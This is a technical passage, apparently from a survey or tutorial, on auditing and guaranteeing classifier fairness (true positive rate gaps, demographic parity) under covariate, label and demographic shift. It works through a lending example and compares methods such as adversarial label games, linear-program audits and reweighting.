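Both groups have a true positive rate of 0.60 under the adversary's labels, but under the true labels the rate is 0.58 in group 1 and 0.61 in group 0, a gap of −0.03. Training overcorrected because a steady income predicts repayment better in group 1, and worse in group 0, under the adversary's labels than it really does. When the lender knew the true probabilities, a weight of 0.153 was enough.

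A gap of −0.03 is still much better than 0.13, but the true labels are only one of the admissible label distributions. Under the others, this classifier's gap ranges from −0.08 to 0.10.

### What the value of the game bounds

Write L for the predictor's log loss on the target and V for the value of the game, which is the objective L + μD at equilibrium. For an applicant whose p is below the cap, the equilibrium makes both labels equally costly:

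−log p + cp + s = −log(1 − p).

Whatever q is, the applicant therefore contributes −log(1 − p) − qs to the objective. Averaged over the target, the first term doesn't involve q. The second doesn't depend on it either, as long as q is admissible, because s consists of the multipliers for the constraints:

E_trg[q s] = θ·E_src[q φ] + λ₁ E_trg[q I₁] + λ₀ E_trg[q I₀],

and feature matching and the group-rate constraint fix every average on the right. So if the constraints are exact and no probability is capped,

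L + μD = V for every admissible label distribution.

With μ = 0 this is the guarantee of Liu and Ziebart, that the log loss is the same for all admissible labels. In the lender's example it looks like this (the labels are in the order of the previous table):

| Labels | L | D | L + μD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.525 | 0.607 | 0.100 | 0.628 |
| Adversary's: 0.84, 0.36, 0.69, 0.43 | 0.628 | 0 | 0.628 |
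| True: 0.8, 0.4, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.633 | −0.027 | 0.628 |
| 0.72, 0.48, 1, 0.35 | 0.644 | −0.078 | 0.628 |

Once the predictor is fixed, these four rows all give the adversary the same objective value. Its labels are a worst case for the sum of the loss and the weighted gap, but they are far from the worst case for the gap alone.

Where a probability is capped, a positive label costs the predictor more than a negative one even after the constraint terms, and the equilibrium adversary sets q to 1. Any admissible distribution with a lower q there gives a smaller total. So with caps, L + μD is at most V, and for positive μ

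D ≤ (V − L)/μ.

This includes the true gap if the true labels are admissible. The inequality limits how far group 1's true positive rate can exceed group 0's, but not the reverse. For negative μ the inequality reverses, and only the opposite gap is limited. Training once with each sign doesn't limit both gaps for a single classifier, since it produces two classifiers with one bound each.

How tight is the bound? The predictor always has the option of giving everyone 0.5. Its log loss is then ln 2, or 0.693, for any labels, and because the group-rate constraint fixes the denominators, both true positive rates are exactly 0.5. So V is at most ln 2. Log loss can't be negative, so D is at most ln 2/μ:

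| μ | Ceiling on D |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 0.211 | 3.3 |

No gap can exceed 1, so the bound is useless once μ is below about 0.69. Even at μ = 1.5, the largest value that Rezaei and colleagues tried, it allows a gap of 46 percentage points. They report that the best μ on COMPAS was consistently close to zero under the larger shifts, where the bound rules nothing out. Using the actual V doesn't fix this. In the lender's example, the bound is still 0.628/0.211, or about 3. A realistic lower limit for L would help more. If the lender knew that its log loss could not fall below 0.6, the bound would be 0.13, but it has no simple way to know that without target labels.

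A lender could lower the ceiling by choosing a large μ, but it would risk a large gap in the other direction. In the earlier case with two identical groups, a weight of 1.5 produced a gap of −0.72.

Errors in the constraints weaken the bound further. If the true source averages or group shares differ from those used in training, the same algebra adds θ times the first error and λ times the second to V. Dividing by μ then magnifies the sum, so at μ = 0.211 an error of 0.01 in V moves the bound by almost 0.05.

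### Computing the range of possible gaps

A lender can get a much better answer by leaving the game aside and auditing the finished classifier. Once p is fixed, the gap is linear in the labels, and so are the adversary's constraints. Finding the largest or smallest gap is therefore a linear program, a kind of problem that standard software solves quickly even with many thousands of variables. With m target records, the lender maximizes, and then minimizes,

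D = (1/m) Σ q_j p_j (I₁ⱼ/g₁ − I₀ⱼ/g₀)

subject to

(1/m) Σ r_j q_j φ_j = the source averages,

(1/m) Σ q_j I₁ⱼ = g₁ and (1/m) Σ q_j I₀ⱼ = g₀,

0 ≤ q_j ≤ 1 for every record.

As before, the factor r turns source averages into target averages if the target covers the source. The program works for classifiers trained by any method, whether they output yes-or-no decisions or probabilities.

The result is an interval that contains the true gap if the true labels are admissible. It can be wide because the labels that produce its endpoints are extreme. A linear program like this one has an optimal solution in which the number of labels strictly between 0 and 1 is at most the number of equality constraints. With 400 target records, 20 features and two group rates, that is at most 22 labels, so at least 378 applicants are certain to repay or certain to default. A lender may reasonably find such a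 population implausible, but the matched averages don't rule it out. Excluding it requires more features or an explicit assumption that similar people have similar labels.

Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions*, built an audit of this kind for a related problem. They study programmes such as job training, where the true positives are the people who would find work with the training but not without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so the data are compatible with many true positive rates. The rates become identifiable if training never prevents anyone from finding work. That assumption can't be tested, so they also compute the exact range of rates when it fails to a limited degree.

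In their problem the number of true positives is also unknown, so unknowns appear in both the numerator and the denominator of each rate. They rescale the unknowns so that the denominator becomes 1, which makes the program for a true positive rate linear again. They can do this for each group separately because they assume nothing that links the groups. But feature matching links them. In the lender's example, every additional repayer with a steady income in group 1 means one fewer in group 0, and a single rescaling can't set both groups' denominators to 1. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) also bounds a difference of two such ratios, and its bounds may be wider than necessary. Fixing g₁ and g₀ removes the problem, and a lender who is unsure of them can repeat the program over a grid of values.

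Reporting the interval is better than reporting one number from it. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, make this case for lenders who know the outcomes but not the applicants' race. They call any single estimate of a disparity "fundamentally spurious" when the data don't determine it. The zero gap at the end of training is one such estimate. The interval supports a firm conclusion only if it is narrow or lies entirely on one side of zero.

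### An audit of two types of applicant

Suppose group 1 consists of two equally common types of applicant, A and B. A trained classifier gives a probability of 0.8 to type A, 0.4 to type B, and 0.6 to everyone in group 0. Half of group 1 is truly positive, so q_A and q_B must add up to 1.

Group 0's true positive rate is 0.6 whoever the repayers are, because everyone in the group has the same chance of approval. Group 1's is 0.8 q_A + 0.4 q_B, or 0.4 + 0.4 q_A. The gap is therefore

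D = 0.4 q_A − 0.2,

which runs from −0.2, when only type B repays, to 0.2, when only type A does. If both types have labels of 0.5, the gap is exactly zero. A measured gap of zero is thus compatible with a true gap of 20 percentage points in either direction.

Now let the source data fix q_A at 0.7, which they can do if the lender matches a feature for type A and covariate shift holds. The interval shrinks to a single gap of 0.08. But this depends on the group share. Suppose the lender gets that share wrong while q_A stays at 0.7:

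| Assumed share of positives in group 1 | q_A | q_B | True positive rate of group 1 | Computed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (correct) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

A ten-point error in the share either halves the computed gap or nearly doubles it. Errors of this size are realistic, since the cautious model in the earlier lender example estimated 56 repayers out of 100 in group 0, when there were 48.

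If the lender instead used a cut-off and approved everyone with a probability above 0.5, it would approve type A and all of group 0, and reject type B. Group 1's true positive rate would equal q_A and group 0's would be 1, so the gap could be anything from −1 to 0. At q_A = 0.7 the gap would be −0.3, so the cut-off would heavily favour group 0, whereas random approvals based on the same scores would slightly favour group 1.

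### Why demographic parity is different

*P2NIA* (2025), a paper on auditing models from outside, calls access to the true labels "a strong assumption". Demographic parity does not require that access.

The parity equation in the game doesn't include the adversary's labels, so a classifier that satisfies it on the target sample does so under any label distribution, including the equilibrium adversary's and the true one. This guarantee requires neither density ratios nor the covariate shift assumption. If a recession changes who repays, or if the estimated ratios are badly wrong, the log loss gets worse but the approval rates on that sample stay equal across groups.

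Even if approval rates are equal in the sample, they may differ among applicants outside it because of sampling error. With 200 applicants from each group and about half of them approved, the difference in approval rates has a 95 percent margin of error of about ten percentage points. With 10,000 from each group, the margin is about 1.4 points. Parity can also fail when the mix of applicants changes. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* proves that if the groups' repayment rates change while each group's repayers and defaulters keep their own distributions of features, a fixed non-trivial classifier can't satisfy parity both before and after the change, apart from degenerate cases.

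Of the three definitions, a lender can enforce only parity on the new population. But parity is also the only one that lets the lender approve half of group 0 at random, and that objection stands even though parity is easy to check.

### Why not penalize the absolute gap?

The game bounds the gap D in only one direction because the penalty μD is signed. Penalizing the absolute gap instead, using μ|D| with a positive μ, breaks the structure that makes the game solvable.

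In the example with two types, the labels (1, 0) and (0, 1) for A and B both give an absolute gap of 0.2, but their average, (0.5, 0.5), gives zero. The signed gap at the average of two label distributions is always the average of their signed gaps, and this linearity lets the players move in either order without changing the value of the game. With the absolute gap, an adversary who moves first has to choose the gap's direction, and the predictor can then adjust to those labels. An adversary who moves second can choose whichever direction is worse for the predictor. The two orders can therefore have different values, in which case no single pair p and q is an equilibrium. The formulas for p and q also need a charge c of known sign for each group, and with the absolute gap that sign depends on everyone's labels together.

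The predictor's problem is still convex. For a given p, the worst case is the larger of two ordinary worst cases, one with weight μ and one with weight −μ, and the larger of two convex functions is convex. A predictor that minimized this worst case would bound D in both directions, with |D| ≤ ln 2/μ for every admissible label distribution, because predicting 0.5 for everyone still keeps the value at or below ln 2. At μ = 10, the bound is less than seven percentage points.

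Keeping the gap small for all admissible labels reduces accuracy, because the predictor has to give similar probabilities to people whose labels the data leave open. With q_A free, group 1's true positive rate stops depending on the labels only if types A and B get the same probability. Training would also have to track two label distributions instead of one. Rezaei and colleagues look for a zero of the signed gap, which keeps training simple but gives up the two-sided bound.

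### What a finite-sample guarantee would need

A guarantee for a lender with limited data would be that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the samples, the true gap lies between −ε and ε. The lender could try to get one by replacing each equality in the linear program with an interval wide enough to contain the true value, then recomputing the largest and smallest gap. In the example with two types, the gap equals 0.2(q_A/g − 1), where g is the share of positives in group 1. If the intervals estimated from the data are 0.65 to 0.75 for q_A and 0.45 to 0.55 for g, the gap is between 0.04 and 0.13.

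Ordinary sampling theory is enough to set the intervals for the source averages, and Liu and Ziebart already loosen their constraints this way. Intervals for the group shares are much harder to set, because the cautious model's estimate can stay wrong even with exact ratios and unlimited data. These intervals have to come from another linear program. If the lender matches only the overall share of repayers in group 0, its two repayment probabilities must add up to 1.2, and the number of repayers in the target can be anything from 36 to 84.

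Errors in the estimated density ratios can matter even more. If the features lie between −1 and 1, these errors can move each matched average by as much as E_trg|r̂ − r|. In the earlier example with fairly accurate densities, the bound on that error was 0.22, more than four times the typical sampling error of 0.05 for 400 records. All of these intervals also assume covariate shift, which the unlabelled data can't confirm.

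The lender would also need fresh data for the audit. The search for μ sets the gap to zero on one target sample, so that sample can't provide an independent check.

Some results for covariate shift do hold for finite samples, though they concern other quantities. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025) proves that the error of one adaptation method shrinks in proportion to 1/n for parametric models, but this is prediction error. *Calibrated Counterfactual Conformal Fairness (C3F)* (2025) comes closer to fairness. Its classifier outputs a set of possible labels for each person, and a theorem limits how far each group's coverage (the share of people whose set contains the true label) can fall below the promised level. The shortfall is at most

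√[(1 + B) log(2k/δ) / 2n],

where k is the number of groups, n is the number of labelled source records in the group, and 1 + B bounds the mean square of its importance weights. With two groups, 200 records in each and δ = 0.05, the shortfall is at most 0.10 without a shift. With a mean square of 15, about that of the two larger German shifts, it grows to 0.41, and a promise of 90 percent coverage guarantees only 49 percent. A bound that relies on importance weights inherits their weakness under large shifts.

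Equalized opportunity is hard to audit even with labels, because only people whose true label is positive count. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports wider confidence intervals for it than for demographic parity on both Adult and COMPAS. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), an auditor queries a model until it has enough evidence. For one model that met the standard, this took an average of 2,711 queries when the auditor saw only decisions and 1,060 when it also saw scores. Both figures are much higher than those for demographic parity.

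With a few labels from the target distribution, however, the lender could estimate how fair its classifier is there. Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, combine a small labelled sample with many unlabelled records and use a regression to fill in the missing outcomes. In two medical audits, this cut the variance by about half compared with using the labelled records alone, roughly the same gain as doubling their number. A lender that randomizes its approvals could even use its own loans. Each repaid loan counts as 1/p repayers, where p is that applicant's probability of approval, so once the loans mature the lender can estimate how many repayers it turned away. It can then assess whether its past decisions were fair, but too late to help the applicants it rejected.

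*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method with a high-confidence fairness guarantee for a population that stays the same. The method transforms the data so that, except with probability δ, no model trained on the result can violate demographic parity by more than ε, where the user sets both ε and δ. It trains an adversary to predict each person's group from the transformed data, because the better the adversary does, the larger the violation a later model could produce.

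The algorithm sets aside part of the data and trains a candidate and an adversary on the rest. It then uses the held-out data to compute a confidence interval for the difference in positive rates, with δ/2 for each end so that the bound covers both directions. If the interval stays within ε, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found" and doesn't test another candidate on the same data, because repeated attempts would eventually pass by luck. With δ = 0.1, the method violated the fairness limit in at most 10% of runs and returned a solution in at least 90%. Several competing methods met the limit on validation data but often broke it on test data, which supports using a held-out test.

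The 2021 method has no counterpart to ε, δ or the option of returning nothing. But Luo and colleagues' guarantee doesn't transfer to the lender's problem either. It assumes that all records are independent draws from one distribution, the samples are large enough for a t-test, and the trained adversary is close to the best possible one. Since parity doesn't involve labels, the guarantee still holds after a change in who repays. Luo and colleagues leave shifts in the features or the group to future work, and those are the shifts the lender faces.

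## Guarantees under other assumptions about the shift

If repayment probabilities differ between source and target, the true labels may not be admissible. In that case, neither the equilibrium's bound on the loss nor the linear-program audit is guaranteed to cover the true labels.

### What unlabelled data cannot show

Take again the lender who approves only steady incomes. Group 0 has 20 target applicants with steady incomes and 80 with irregular ones, and group 1's true positive rate is 0.67. The unlabelled data are the same in every row of this table:

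| Change in group 0 | Repayment probability, steady | Repayment probability, irregular | True positive rate | Fairness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (covariate shift) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Both probabilities halve | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Both fall by ten points | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Only irregular incomes suffer | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.67 | 0 |

If the matched features fix the probabilities at 0.8 and 0.4, the audit reports a gap of exactly one third in all four cases. This is still correct in the second row, because a proportional change across a whole group doesn't affect its true positive rate. In the last row there is no actual gap, so a lender who corrected for the reported one would create a gap in the other direction.

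Without target labels, a lender has to assume that something stayed the same. Covariate shift is one such assumption, and several other methods make different ones.

### When only the share of repayers changes

Group-conditional prior shift is the label shift described earlier, in which each group's repayment rate may change but the feature distributions of its repayers and defaulters stay the same. This usually contradicts covariate shift because, by Bayes' rule, an applicant with given features becomes less likely to repay when the group's repayment rate falls.

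*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* proves that a fixed classifier keeps its true and false positive rates under this assumption. A classifier that satisfies equalized odds or equalized opportunity on the source therefore also satisfies it on the target, without retraining.

The lender can also work out the new repayment rates from labelled source data and unlabelled target data. In group 0's source data, 40 of the 60 repayers and 10 of the 40 defaulters had steady incomes, so the lender approves two thirds of repayers and a quarter of defaulters. If π is the new repayment rate, then

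approval rate = (2/3)π + (1/4)(1 − π).

Suppose the shift is milder than before, and 35 of group 0's 100 target applicants have steady incomes. The approval rate is then 0.35, which gives π = 0.24. Covariate shift leads to very different conclusions about the same applicants:

| Group 0 in the target | Group-conditional prior shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers per 100 applicants | 24 | 54 |
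| Repayment probability, steady | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| Repayment probability, irregular | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| True positive rate | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Fairness gap | 0 | 0.15 |

Once the lender knows π, it can estimate other quantities that normally need target labels. The classifier's error rate in group 0 is π/3 + (1 − π)/4 = 0.27, compared with 0.30 in the source. The share of approved applicants who repay falls from 0.80 to 0.46.

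The paper also bounds the sampling error of the estimated parity gap. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of records, and grows when the classifier approves repayers and defaulters at similar rates, because the equation then barely constrains π. The bound contains unspecified constants, so it gives a rate of convergence but not a numerical guarantee. Lenders also have little use for the bound, because they can count approvals in the target sample directly.

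With the original target of 20 steady and 80 irregular incomes, the equation gives π = −0.12, which is impossible. Under this assumption, group 0's approval rate must lie between 25 and 67 percent, whatever the repayment rate. Unlabelled data can therefore sometimes refute group-conditional prior shift, but never covariate shift. Group-conditional prior shift fails whenever a new kind of repayer appears, such as freelancers who have irregular incomes and pay on time. With 35 steady incomes, the unlabelled data fit both assumptions, and the lender can't tell whether it has a gap of 15 points or none.

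### Why demographic parity cannot survive most prior shifts

Write Δ for a group's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. A group's approval rate is its false positive rate plus πΔ. If approval rates match across groups both before and after the shift, subtracting one equation from the other leaves

(change in π₀) · Δ₀ = (change in π₁) · Δ₁.

This is the impossibility theorem. Parity still holds after the shift only if the classifier is uninformative (Δ = 0) in every group whose repayment rate changed, or if the two changes are in exactly the right ratio. In the lender's case Δ is 5/12 in both groups, so both repayment rates would have to change by the same number of percentage points. A remark in the paper says instead that parity holds if both rates change in the same proportion, which doesn't follow from the proof. If rates of 0.6 and 0.4 both halve, they fall by 30 and 20 percentage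 points, so parity fails when Δ is the same in both groups.

Under covariate shift, both parity and equalized opportunity can drift. A lender who expects group-conditional prior shift instead has a reason to prefer equalized opportunity, because parity needs new thresholds after each shift and equalized opportunity does not.

The paper's algorithm for restoring parity estimates the new repayment rates, corrects each applicant's probability by Bayes' rule, and picks a cut-off for each group that equalizes approvals. On synthetic data it reduced the parity gap from 0.106 to 0.020, while accuracy fell from 0.827 to about 0.81. Choosing cut-offs without correcting the probabilities did nearly as well, with a parity gap of 0.023. Both versions raised the equalized-odds gap from 0.03 to about 0.15, so the lender lost the guarantee that had held under the shift. In a separate test, the equalized-odds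 gap stayed near 0.03 at every level of shift, but the data came from a model in which the assumption holds exactly. The test therefore checks the algebra but doesn't measure how often real populations shift this way.

### Selecting features that stay stable

Some features cause trouble under a shift and others don't, so a lender could simply drop the first kind. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift*, do this with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly influences. They add a variable for the population, with arrows to whatever differs between source and target. They then look for a set of features S that meets two conditions (given here for equalized opportunity):

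1. The probability of a positive label given S is the same in both populations.
2. Within each group, the truly positive people have the same distribution of S in both populations.

One example is diagnosing flu from age group, exposure to the virus and body temperature. Clinicians take the temperature at some sites and patients report it themselves at others, so its relation to flu differs between sites. The method therefore drops temperature and keeps the other two features. In general, it chooses the feature set with the lowest source error among those the graph allows, then trains a classifier on it with an ordinary fairness constraint. This requires labelled source data and a correct graph, but no target data. If the graph allows no feature set, the algorithm returns no classifier.

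The two conditions together are stricter than they look. If the group is among the selected features, then

P(S | a) = P(S | y=1, a) · P(y=1 | a) / P(y=1 | S).

The conditions keep the first and last terms on the right the same in both populations. The middle term doesn't depend on S, and P(S | a) must sum to 1, so if P(y=1 | S) is always positive, the left side can't change. The selected features must therefore keep the same distribution within each group, and only the group sizes and the discarded features can change.

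The method therefore does not cover the lender's problem. If the lender keeps income as a feature, the second condition fails, because group 0's repayers now have irregular incomes more often. If it drops income, the first condition fails, because group 0's repayment rate fell from 60 to 48 percent. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions exclude shifts in direct causes of the outcome. They also write that the conditions for equalized opportunity are untestable without target labels. The conditions cannot be confirmed without those labels, but they can be refuted, because the equation implies that at least one is false if a selected feature's distribution has changed within a group.

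Their theorem is that the resulting classifier has the smallest worst-case error of all fair classifiers over the populations that meet the two conditions. The proof relies on one such population in which the discarded features are pure noise, so a classifier gains nothing by using them. But the proof compares the worst-case error of other classifiers with the chosen classifier's error on the source, which differs from that classifier's worst-case error when the group sizes change.

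Suppose nearly everyone in group 1 repays with a probability close to 0.9, nearly everyone in group 0 repays with a probability close to 0.05, and group 1 makes up 70 percent of the source. The fair classifier with the fewest source errors approves almost everybody and is wrong about 36 percent of the time. If group 0 later makes up nearly the whole population, that classifier is wrong about 95 percent of the time. Rejecting everybody is just as fair and is wrong at most about 90 percent of the time, whatever the group sizes. The theorem holds if the group sizes stay fixed. The fairness guarantee doesn't depend on the theorem, whether or not the group sizes change.

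In a hospital case study, Singh and colleagues predicted acute kidney injury from about 24,000 patient records, with sex as the group. They removed half of the women from the source at random and deleted one blood test from half of the target records. Their method dropped that test. Adding the fairness constraint then reduced the violation of equalized odds on the target by 47 percent and reduced predictive performance by 0.8 percent. Both shifts were artificial and of the kind that the graph allowed for. In their flu simulation, when the shift was small, the method discarded a feature that was still useful.

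### Bounding how far a violation can grow

A lender may want to know how unfair its current classifier could become if it is not retrained. In *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) bound the worst fairness violation for any given classifier when an adversary chooses the target population within a limit on the size of the shift. This adversary can change who is in the target population, unlike the adversary in the 2021 game.

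For demographic parity under covariate shift, let β be a group's approval rate in the source, and let w be the group's target density divided by its source density at each point. The change in the approval rate is the covariance between w and the decision, and a covariance is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations. This gives the theorem:

parity gap in target ≤ parity gap in source + Σ √(β(1 − β) · Var(w)),

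where the sum runs over the two groups. When group 0 goes from 50 steady incomes to 20, w is 0.4 for steady incomes and 1.6 for irregular ones, and its variance is 0.36. With β = 0.5 the bound is √(0.25 × 0.36) = 0.3. The actual approval rates are 50 and 20 percent, so here the bound is exact.

The bound gets loose quickly with continuous features. If one group's feature is Gaussian and its mean moves by d standard deviations, the variance of w is exp(d²) − 1. With d = 1 and half the group approved, the bound allows the approval rate to change by 0.66, although the largest possible change is 0.34. Above d of about 1.3, it allows a change of more than 1, which makes it useless. Importance weighting has the same weakness, since it also depends on the variance of the weights.

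For equalized opportunity, the theorem requires a range for each group's true positive rate and bounds the gap by the largest difference the ranges allow. Finding these ranges is generally the hard part, but it is easy in the lender example. If s is the share of steady incomes in a group, the group's true positive rate under covariate shift is 2s/(1 + s). If s stays between 20 and 50 percent in both groups, both rates stay between 1/3 and 2/3, so the gap can't exceed 1/3.

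When the repayment rates change but the features of repayers and defaulters do not, the parity gap grows by at most the sum over groups of |change in π| · |Δ|. In the example where group 0's rate falls from 0.60 to 0.24, this bound is 0.36 × 5/12 = 0.15, again the exact value. But if both groups' rates fell by 36 points, the bound would be 0.30 while the true gap stayed at zero, because the bound ignores the direction of each change. The bound also implies a trade-off that a lender may not welcome, because a classifier that better separates repayers from defaulters has a larger Δ, so its parity can drift more.

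Chen and colleagues tested the bounds on about 1.6 million US census records, with sex as the group and an income above $50,000 as the label. A statistical test suggested that differences between states were closer to covariate shift, and changes from 2014 to 2018 closer to label shift. Across states, the parity bound was useful only at some cut-offs. Over time, the label-shift bound was too high but of the right order of magnitude. Real shifts often mix the two types, and the bounds can't then simply be added, because computing the second would require information about an intermediate population that nobody has observed.

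All of these bounds also require a limit on the shift. The lender can estimate this limit from unlabelled target data for covariate shift, but for a change in repayment rates it must use the equation for π above or guess.

### High-confidence guarantees when subgroup sizes change

The bounds of Chen and colleagues apply to populations and leave out sampling error. *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) gives a guarantee that includes it, but under a narrower assumption. It assumes that some subgroups become more or less common while each subgroup's joint distribution of features and labels stays the same.

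If the subgroups are the same two groups whose true positive rates the lender compares, a shift in their proportions doesn't change the gap between those rates, since each group's rate depends only on that group. A shift in another attribute can change the gap. Suppose group 1's true positive rate is 0.65 everywhere, while group 0's is 0.8 in cities and 0.5 in the countryside. If half of group 0's repayers live in each, its overall rate is also 0.65 and the gap is zero. If 80 percent of them live in the countryside in the target population, the rate drops to 0.56 and the gap becomes 0.09.

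The algorithm, called Shifty, needs no target records, only labelled source data with the subgroup recorded and either the new subgroup shares or a range for each. Like the method of Luo and colleagues, it trains a candidate classifier on part of the data and tests it on the rest. In the test, it weights each record by its subgroup's new share divided by its old share, then computes a confidence bound on the weighted unfairness. If the lender knows only a range for the shares, the algorithm uses the worst bound within that range. For example, if 30 to 80 percent of group 0's repayers might live in the countryside, the gap could be anywhere from −0.06 to 0.09 before allowing for sampling error. The algorithm returns the candidate only if it passes the test, so the probability of returning a classifier that is unfair on the target is at most δ.

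These weights take one value per subgroup, so the lender avoids estimating densities over 20 features. The weights can still be large. If a subgroup grows from 1 to 20 percent of the population, each of its records gets a weight of 20, and 10,000 source records contain only about 100 people from it. The guarantee fails if the distribution within a subgroup changes, for instance if rural applicants' incomes become less steady. It also can't cover a subgroup that is missing from the source.

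Such guarantees can greatly reduce accuracy. In the comparisons in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026), Shifty reached low unfairness in every setting, but its accuracy stayed close to 0.5 on COMPAS and was up to 0.3 below that of ordinary training on Adult. When the classifiers were trained on Californian census data and used in other states, Shifty again had the lowest unfairness and lost a lot of accuracy. Random guessing would also satisfy every definition of fairness used here, and its accuracy would be about 0.5 on COMPAS, where the two labels are fairly balanced.

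### Testing the assumptions with a few target labels

A small random sample of labelled target applicants can distinguish between assumptions that fit the unlabelled data equally well. To get this sample, the lender has to approve some applicants at random, including people it would normally reject, and wait for the loans to mature.

Comparing repayment rates takes far fewer labels than comparing true positive rates. In the example with 35 steady incomes, the predicted repayment rate for group 0 is 54 percent under covariate shift and 24 percent under group-conditional prior shift. Among 50 randomly chosen applicants from this group, about 27 or about 12 would repay, with a standard error of 3 or 4, so 50 labels are enough to reject at least one of the two assumptions. The predicted true positive rates, 0.52 and 0.67, are much harder to tell apart because only repayers count toward them.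 With 27 repayers, the standard error is about 0.10.

Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, show how to get more out of such a sample. Like Gao and Gronsbell's method, prediction-powered inference adds a model's predictions for many unlabelled records to a few true labels. For a true positive rate, the estimate is

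T + ω(M_all − M_lab),

where T is the rate computed from the true labels. M_lab is the rate in the same labelled sample with the model's predicted probabilities in place of the labels, and M_all is that rate in the labelled and unlabelled records together. The number ω sets how much the correction counts, and the method estimates it from the data so as to minimize the variance.

Suppose the lender labels 100 applicants from group 0, and by chance 45 of them have steady incomes instead of 35. If 36 of these and 22 of the others repay, T is 36/58 = 0.62. A model that predicts 0.8 for applicants with steady incomes and 0.4 for the others also gives M_lab = 0.62, but over the whole target it gives M_all = 0.52. With ω = 1, the best value when the model is right, the correction removes the effect of the unlucky sample and the estimate becomes 0.52.

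If the model is right and unlabelled records are plentiful, this lowers the variance by 59 percent in the example. The standard error for 100 labels falls from 0.068 to 0.043, as if the lender had about 245 labels. If repayment probabilities have dropped to 0.46 and 0.12 and the lender still uses the model trained on the source, the estimate still converges to the correct rate of 0.67, and the variance falls by 23 percent. The method needs no assumption about how the source relates to the target, because every label in it comes from the target.

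Zou and colleagues also give a version for labelled and unlabelled records with different distributions. It weights the labelled records by the odds of being unlabelled. If the labelled records are the source and the unlabelled ones the target, these are the importance weights 1/r up to a constant. This version does assume covariate shift, and it requires the source to cover the target. A lender can therefore estimate the same true positive rate twice, once from target labels alone and once from reweighted source labels. If the two estimates differ by much more than their sampling errors, either covariate shift is false or the estimated weights are wrong. (If both estimates use the same unlabelled records, their errors are correlated, and the test has to allow for that.)

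The other assumptions can also be checked. Under group-conditional prior shift, the rate from target labels should match the unweighted source rate. Under demographic shift, it should match the source rate within each subgroup. For the causal method, the repayment probabilities given the selected features should be the same in the source and the target, and so should the features of repayers.

These tests have limited power in small samples. The theory behind prediction-powered inference is for large samples, and in the simulations without a shift, confidence intervals had close to their nominal coverage with 1,000 labels. A lender with 50 labels, perhaps 12 of them repayers, may not get that coverage. Agreement between two true positive rates also doesn't confirm covariate shift. If every repayment probability in group 0 has halved, the estimates agree and the fairness gap is correct, but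 the lender will have half as many repayers as it expects. It could detect the change only from the share of repayers in the labelled sample.

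## Other adversaries and what they protect against

The adversary in Rezaei and colleagues' method chooses only the labels of the target population. In other methods, the adversary can change the weights of the training records, the density ratios or people's features. The methods also differ in how much target data they need, and some search for the worst-case loss but not the worst-case fairness gap.

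### Reweighting the training records

In *Ensuring Fairness Beyond the Training Data*, Mandal, Deng and colleagues (2020) took a classifier with a parity gap of at most 0.02 on the COMPAS data and found weights for the same records that raised the gap to at least 0.2. The distribution of each single feature looked almost the same after the reweighting, so comparing features one at a time would not have revealed the problem.

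Their method uses no target data. The adversary gives each training record a weight of zero or more, and the weights sum to 1. Write L(h, w) for the weighted loss of classifier h, D(h, w) for its weighted fairness gap (as an absolute value), W for the set of allowed weights and τ for the largest gap the lender accepts. The problem is

min over h of max over w in W of L(h, w), subject to D(h, w′) ≤ τ for every w′ in W.

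The weights w′ used to test fairness can differ from the weights w that maximize the loss, so the method searches for the worst-case fairness gap, unlike the game of Rezaei and colleagues. The gap can be defined by demographic parity or equalized odds, since the lender knows the labels of its training records.

In the general theory, W contains all possible weights, which makes the fairness requirement too strict. The adversary can put all of group 1's weight on one approved applicant and all of group 0's on one rejected applicant, which makes the parity gap 1. Only a classifier that treats nearly everybody the same can prevent this. Equalized opportunity is no easier to satisfy in the lender's example. The adversary can compare a repayer with a steady income in group 1 to a repayer with an irregular income in group 0, so both must have the same chance of approval. Since the lender cannot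 tell repayers from defaulters with the same income, it has to treat all incomes alike.

In their robustness tests, Mandal and colleagues used a much smaller set of weights. Each of the n records had a weight between (1 − κ)/n and (1 + κ)/n, and each group kept its total weight. If the lender approves a share β of a group, these weights can change that share by at most κ times the smaller of β and 1 − β. This is at most κ/2, so no classifier's parity gap can grow by more than κ. The earlier shift, which took group 0 from 50 steady incomes to 20, needs weights of 0.4/n and 1.6/n. The set therefore covers it only if κ is at least 0.6, and the shift changes group 0's approval rate by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

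These weights can also represent shifts other than covariate shift, because they apply to whole records, including labels. With κ = 0.6, the adversary could give low weights to group 0's 40 repayers with steady incomes and high weights to the 10 defaulters, which would lower the group's repayment probability for steady incomes from 0.8 to 0.5. But no weighting can add a kind of applicant missing from the training data.

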